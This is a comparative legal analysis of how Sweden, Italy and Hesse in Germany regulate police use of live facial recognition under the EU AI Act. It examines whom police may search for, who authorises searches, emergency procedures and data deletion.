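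The EU has also delayed some safeguards for permitted live searches. These include automatic logs of when each use started and ended, and a rule that two trained people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National law may waive the two-person rule for police. Until December 2027, the Act requires only that police do not rely solely on the software.

The fundamental rights assessment is safer, because Article 5 itself requires it. For that reason, the European Commission told police in its 2025 guidelines to carry one out even before the high-risk rules applied, and the requirement still stands. The Omnibus lets police complete parts of it by referring to their data protection assessment. This saves paperwork, but it may also tempt a force to skip issues that a data protection assessment does not cover, such as whether the cameras would keep people away from a demonstration.

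## How Sweden, Italy and Germany have drawn the line

Sweden has adopted most of the exceptions in Article 5 of the AI Act. Italy's new rules on preventing danger and those of the German state of Hesse focus on people at risk. Swedish police may use live recognition to look for a convicted murderer, but not for a suicidal woman whom nobody has harmed. Under the Italian rules, police may look for the woman, but may look for the murderer only if he threatens somebody.

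### Sweden: a permit for one person

Sweden's Act 2026:806 came into force on 1 July 2026. According to the text in the official statute book, Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om användning av AI-system för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid för brottsbekämpande ändamål* (2026), the police and the Security Service may use live recognition only if it is absolutely necessary to locate or identify a particular person, who must be one of the following:

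1. a suspected victim of kidnapping, human trafficking or exploitation for sexual services;
2. a missing person whom police suspect to be a victim of crime;
3. someone who poses an imminent risk of committing a serious crime that endangers another person's life or physical safety;
4. someone reasonably suspected of an offence in Annex II of the AI Act, if the sentence can reach four years or more;
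5. someone convicted of such an offence, so that the state can carry out the sentence.

The second category is narrower than it could be under the AI Act, which lets countries include any missing person. It covers an abducted child. Unless police have some reason to suspect a crime, it excludes a woman who left home by choice, even if she has written a suicide note, and a six-year-old who has wandered off in a town centre. The gap probably exists because the Swedish Act applies only to work under Sweden's law on personal data in crime-fighting. The Swedish Act does not specify whether police could search for a lost child under general data protection law instead.

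Each permit must state whom the police are looking for, why, during what period and in which area. The period can't exceed one month, and neither the period nor the area may be greater than absolutely necessary. A watchlist of 17,000 people would need 17,000 permits, so police in Stockholm could not work the way the Met does. But the Act does not limit how many permits can cover the same place. If twenty permits covered Malmö's central station in the same month, cameras could scan everyone there every day, even though each permit might be lawful.

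In *Polisens användning av AI för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid*, a report by the Swedish parliament's justice committee, the government explains what "absolutely necessary" means. Police may not use the technology routinely, and as a rule they must first exhaust other ways of finding the person, unless those would be hopeless or take an unreasonable amount of work. This would rule out using it to find the man who missed his shoplifting hearing, even if theft were in Annex II, because police can look for him at his address.

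Other parts of the law are looser. For the third category, the government starts from a specific crime that would deserve at least six months in prison. That seems low compared with the AI Act's "specific, substantial and imminent threat", although there must also be a danger to life or safety. The fourth category includes attempting, preparing or conspiring to commit a listed offence, if that alone can bring four years in prison. The Greens wanted police to meet a higher standard of suspicion before searching for a suspect. Sandström's (2025) bachelor's thesis at Lund University, *Ansiktsigenkänning med AI-system*, compared an earlier version of the proposal with the AI Act and concluded that the proposal's conditions were easier to satisfy. The thesis predates the final Swedish Act, but the rule on attempts and conspiracies is an example of the looser conditions it describes.

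### What Swedish police must do afterwards

In an emergency, Swedish police may start scanning without a permit, but they must record their reasons and apply for one within 24 hours. The AI Act's wording might lead police to stop scanning after 23 hours and never apply. Under the Swedish Act, police who stop early must still report the search, and a prosecutor or court decides whether it was justified. If it was not, the police must delete the data.

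The Act has no rule of its own on the templates of passers-by who do not match. As in much of Europe, general law on police data covers them. The Swedish statute therefore lacks a requirement for automatic and almost instant deletion, the safeguard that mattered most to the English judges in 2020.

Sweden does more than the AI Act requires to inform the person police were looking for. Anyone whom police identify or locate in a criminal investigation must be told as soon as this would no longer harm the investigation. Secrecy can delay the notice, and if secrecy still prevents it after 18 months, the authorities may decide never to send it. The duty does not cover intelligence work, where the government thought notices would defeat the purpose, or passers-by, whose names police do not know. The government also planned to require police to report every use to the data protection authority.

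The committee's majority backed the bill, and the Social Democrats, the largest opposition party, entered no reservation. The Centre Party wanted parliament to reject it. The Left and the Greens wanted stronger safeguards and an expiry date. The government refused the expiry date and promised a review about three years after the law took effect, starting in mid-2029. Unlike an expiry date, the review would not force parliament to vote again.

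Live recognition software makes a template of every face, which the cameras alone would never produce. The committee should therefore have been more doubtful of the government's argument that live recognition collects no new information because the cameras are already filming and the software only processes the pictures. The government was also confident that AI has the potential to be "completely objective" and so could reduce discrimination, but the British tests showed differences by race and sex at low thresholds, and the Act sets no threshold.

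In August, *Då införs AI-ansiktsigenkänning i realtid* (Gräsberg, 2026) reported that police in southern Sweden planned to start using live recognition in Malmö in the autumn. Jimmy Lindin, who heads the section for camera surveillance and analysis there, hoped it would help them arrest more contract killers. The law suits this purpose well. Murder is in Annex II, and a picture from the scene may be enough to search for an unidentified gunman. He may also leave the country within hours, which is one of the government's examples of when police may start without a permit.

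### Italy before the decree

Italy wrote its law after two failed attempts to manage without one. The first was the live system that the data protection authority blocked in 2021. It could hold up to 10,000 faces for comparison, according to Biometric Update's *Real time facial recognition system deployment blocked by Italian data protection authority*. The authority accepted that the system would immediately delete the images of people who were not suspects, but it feared that scanning everyone would change the nature of surveillance. German judges had reasoned similarly about number plates.

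The second was in football stadiums. IrpiMedia, an Italian investigative outlet, revealed it in 2023. In 2014 the company behind the system reportedly tested it on 22,000 fans to identify five people of interest. In March 2025 the interior minister, Matteo Piantedosi, told senators that the system complied with privacy law. Within about three months, the data protection authority had objected and his ministry had suspended the system.

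The digital rights group Hermes Center (2026) reported that Italy's Parliament had again extended its moratorium on facial recognition cameras in public places, to the end of 2027. The group added that Italy had not yet passed the national law that Article 5 requires, which also kept the police from using live recognition.

In September 2025 parliament delegated the task of writing that law to the government. Ministers approved a first draft on 10 June 2026 and a revised one on 4 August.

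### Whom Italian police may search for

Article 8 of the decree lets police use live recognition for two purposes: to prevent a specific and serious threat, such as a terrorist attack or a danger to people's lives, and to search for missing people or victims of kidnapping, human trafficking or sexual exploitation. A missing person does not have to be a suspected victim of crime, so police may use it to look for the suicidal woman. The wording also covers the woman who left by choice, and only the test of strict necessity protects her from such a search.

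The rules are less clear about fugitives. In June, Piantedosi named them among the "exceptional" cases, according to The Local's *Italy approves first rules on use of AI by police* (2026), but Article 8 does not mention them. The draft also included Article 359-ter of the code of criminal procedure. Camera dei Deputati's *Osservazioni e raccomandazioni in materia di utilizzo di intelligenza artificiale* (2026), a critical submission to the lower house of parliament, raised the relationship between the two articles as a problem. It also asked parliament to exclude drug trafficking from live recognition. That request would make little sense if Article 8 were the only legal basis, so the code may well be what allows live searches for suspects.

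The business daily Il Sole 24 Ore describes the procedure in the version of 4 August. The request comes from a police chief, a provincial commander of the Carabinieri or the Guardia di Finanza (Italy's two militarised police forces), or the head of a central service. The public prosecutor in the district capital decides. A permit must specify the area and the people sought. It lasts up to 15 days, and the prosecutor may extend it by another 15.

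In urgent cases, Italian police may start using live facial recognition after telling the prosecutor, even orally. They then have 24 hours to make a formal request, and the prosecutor has another 24 hours to decide, according to Il Post's *È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche modifica* (2026). Cameras could therefore scan a station for up to two days without approval from anyone outside the police, although the prosecutor would know from the start.

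Police must build a separate database of faces for each search and delete it when the permit expires. They may use police archives and lawfully obtained pictures, but not collections scraped from the internet. This rule is much stricter than London's because it ties each database to a stated purpose as well as requiring its deletion.

### The seven-day rule and the quarrel with Brussels

Reports about the decree often mention that police must delete images after seven days. This rule is in Article 10, which covers recordings and caused most of the trouble.

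The first draft would have let the system automatically process the biometric data of everyone who entered any place or event with "public order and security" needs. Il Post's *Come funzionerebbe il riconoscimento facciale che vuole il governo* (2026) explains that police would have kept the data for seven days and could have searched it if somebody committed a crime. In stadiums they could also have matched names from electronic tickets with pictures of the seats. The government maintained that collecting the data and recognising people were separate steps, but the difference is small for a demonstrator, since police would have held biometric templates of everyone in the square.

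Opposition parties protested outside the prime minister's office under the slogan "No to Italy's Big Brother", Eunews reported. *EU warns Italy over facial recognition* (Magenta, 2026) reports that the European Commission had already objected publicly at the end of July. il Giornale's *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026) describes a week of friction within the governing coalition, between Fratelli d'Italia, the prime minister's party, and its smaller partner Forza Italia.

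The version of 4 August kept the seven-day storage period but removed the advance processing. Police may store video of a march or a sports match, but may run facial recognition on it only after a crime, to confirm the identity of someone they already suspect. This change meets the strongest objection, though police can still keep footage of everyone at a march for seven days.

The data protection authority had backed the draft in July, subject to conditions. Under the draft, police who run a live search without a valid permit must stop, delete everything and not use the results, "without prejudice to data lawfully obtained on another legal basis". One of the authority's conditions was that the law define those other cases, because a vague exception would seriously weaken the rule. The government left the exception as it was, apart from adding a reference to the general law on police data.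 Il Sole 24 Ore reported that this was said to be one reason for the delay in publishing the decree.

The clause can be read as protecting only ordinary security video. A station's recording does not become unlawful because somebody ran face software on it without permission, and police may need it to investigate a stabbing. But the wording could also cover the list of people the software recognised, which the deletion rule should destroy. One more sentence, limiting the exception to video that police would have held anyway, would have removed the ambiguity.

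Italy's rules came into force on 30 September 2026, according to *Da oggi la Polizia può usare le telecamere IA* (2026), from the Italian news digest Zazoom. McConvey (2026) reported the change to the biometrics industry the next day in *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition*. The rules give police the legal power, but they still need a permit, a person to look for and suitable cameras to use it.

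### Should a prosecutor or a judge decide?

Italian ministers presented the August version as requiring checks by both a prosecutor and a judge. The deputy justice minister, Francesco Paolo Sisto of Forza Italia, said the two would divide control in different ways, but Il Post noted that he did not explain how. But for live searches under Article 8, the prosecutor alone decides.

Il Post explains that this is controversial in Italy because a prosecutor represents one side. In other areas of criminal procedure, a judge who is not a party to the case authorises intrusive measures. The problem is worse because the prosecutors' offices in the district capitals also lead Italian investigations into terrorism and kidnapping for ransom, so the office that approves a live search may already be running the case. The EU's Court of Justice raised concerns about this kind of involvement in its ruling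 on phone data.

Sweden partly avoids this by splitting approval between courts and prosecutors. A court decides, on the prosecutor's application, when police want to investigate or prosecute a crime. A prosecutor decides when they want to prevent or detect a crime or carry out a sentence. Police therefore need a court's approval to look for a murder suspect, but only a prosecutor's to look for a convicted murderer. The government argued that prosecutors do no intelligence work, are independent of the police and are on call at all hours, while ordinary courts have little experience of intelligence matters. It also regarded live recognition as a police investigative method, like the DNA-based family research that Swedish prosecutors have been able to approve since July 2025.

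The Swedish Bar Association opposed giving prosecutors this role and objected to the lack of a public advocate, a lawyer who represents privacy interests when a court considers secret surveillance. It did not object to the rest of the proposal. The government answered that live recognition reveals nothing about the content of a conversation and is less intrusive than secret surveillance, and that courts need a quick procedure.

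The argument from speed is weak in both countries because police may start at once in an emergency and ask for authorisation afterwards. Without that argument, the case for letting prosecutors decide depends mostly on habit and on the claim that the intrusion is small.

A judge may not restrain the police much either if the court hears only their side. In Sweden, nobody can appeal a prosecutor's decision. The prosecutor can appeal if a court refuses a permit, which the government welcomed because it would let case law develop. But when a court grants a permit, no participant has a reason to appeal, so the higher courts will mainly hear arguments that the lower courts were too strict. Adding a public advocate would correct this at little cost.

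### Germany: the streets and the station

In Germany, the states make laws on preventing danger, while the federal parliament makes laws on prosecuting crime and carrying out sentences. Hesse amended its police law in December 2024 to allow live facial recognition with a judge's order. In the streets around Frankfurt's main station, an area known for drug dealing and prostitution, police may use it to look for missing people, victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and people who threaten lives or plan a terrorist attack.

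Frankfurt's police can therefore search for the abducted child and the suicidal woman, and for the murderer if there is reason to think he is about to kill again. A search meant only to return him to prison is a matter for federal criminal procedure, and a state cannot use its police law to fill the gap there.

Before this, police in the German state of Saxony had introduced a similar system, PerIS, in a 2019 pilot project to combat serious cross-border crime, and Berlin's police later borrowed it, according to Biometric Update's *Police in Germany using live facial recognition*. The Left Party politician Niklas Schrader called its use from police vehicles a serious infringement of the rights "of even those who are not affected". Much of the system remained secret, which is hard to reconcile with the German requirement that a statute set out such powers in advance.

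The Federal Police guard Germany's railways, including the station building, under federal law, so Hesse's rules cover a missing girl who arrives by train only once she walks out into the street. From 2017 to 2018 the Federal Police tested face matching on about 300 volunteers at Berlin's Südkreuz station. The interior ministry reported that the software recognised about 80 per cent of them and wrongly flagged about one passer-by in a thousand. In 2020 the interior minister, Horst Seehofer, dropped facial recognition from a draft federal police law. A later test at the same station used software that detects behaviour, such as a person lying on the ground.

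The difference between these two tests also helps explain the federal police law that parliament passed in July 2026. Software that detects a fall or a fight does not identify anybody, so the AI Act's ban on live identification does not apply to it, but it also cannot find a missing person. Matching faces on a platform requires a provision that adopts one of Article 5's exceptions; a general power to use intelligent video would not be enough.

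Germans who object to such laws can turn to the Federal Constitutional Court, which found parts of Hesse's police law unconstitutional in 2008 and 2018, over number plate recognition, and in 2023, over software that analyses police databases. In the 2023 case, brought with the help of the civil liberties organisation Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, the judges objected that police could include a great many people in an analysis without a sufficiently specific danger.

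Someone who walks through the station district every day could use these rulings in a constitutional complaint against the cameras. Under the 2018 decision, she would not have to show that the software had ever flagged her. She would find it harder to show that the law is disproportionate, because Hesse requires a judge's order and allows searches only for particular people in danger or particular threats. That is far narrower than the general checks the court struck down.

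### The answers side by side

| | Who may be searched for | Who authorises, and for how long | In an emergency | What police delete | Who is told afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act minimum | Certain victims, missing people, serious threats, Annex II suspects and convicts | Court or independent authority; no fixed maximum | Start, then ask within 24 hours | Everything, if permission is refused | Data protection and AI authorities |
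| Sweden | As above, but missing people only if suspected victims of crime | Court or prosecutor; one month | Start, then ask within 24 hours, even if the search is over | Everything, if the search was not justified | Also the person found, in criminal investigations |
| Italy, Article 8 | Missing people, certain victims, serious threats | Prosecutor; 15 days, plus 15 | Tell the prosecutor, ask within 24 hours; decision within 24 more | Database when the permit ends; data from unauthorised searches, with an unclear exception | EU minimum applies |
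| Hesse | Missing people, certain victims, serious threats | Judge | EU minimum applies | EU minimum applies | EU minimum applies |
| London | Also anyone wanted by the courts, and suspects in local crime | Senior police officer; each deployment | No outside approval to wait for | Unmatched templates at once, watchlist after the session | The public, by signs |

London's policy is the strictest of the five only in its written promise to delete unmatched templates immediately. It is by far the loosest on whom police may look for and on who decides.

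### Why the laws differ

The way countries organise their legal codes explains where they drew the line better than their politics does. Hesse left out fugitives because a German state has no power to legislate on criminal procedure, so the omission is weak evidence of how Hessians weigh privacy against punishment. Italy put prevention in one article and may have put suspects in another code. Sweden tied its Act to crime-fighting data, so the Act does not cover missing people who are not victims of crime. These legal boundaries are older than facial recognition, and police and families would probably find some of the results absurd.

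Sweden's enthusiasm for live facial recognition comes from the politics of crime. The government justified a greater intrusion on privacy by pointing to organised crime, and the contract killings in Malmö gave the police an immediate use for the cameras. Italy's government also campaigned on security, but it removed the most far-reaching part of its own draft law because a coalition partner, the data protection authority and Brussels all pushed for a narrower one.

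Constitutional tradition matters most for who authorises live facial recognition and how much weight lawmakers give to its effect on passers-by. German legislators have to account for a constitutional court that treats every scan as an interference with rights. Sweden has no constitutional court, and its government could describe the technology as a way of processing pictures that police already had. In Italy, the check came from a regulator, which stopped two systems before there was a law.

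The constitution may also restrain Italy later. A submission published by the Camera dei Deputati (2026) argued that if the decree conflicts with the AI Act, Italian judges could refuse to apply it or refer the question to the EU's Court of Justice. The government might also have exceeded the powers parliament delegated to it, since parliament had told it to follow the Act. A defendant found by the cameras could raise either point at trial. The thousands of people scanned along with him would have no trial at which to do so, and because the Italian rules don't provide for notifying them, they may not know to look for a lawyer.
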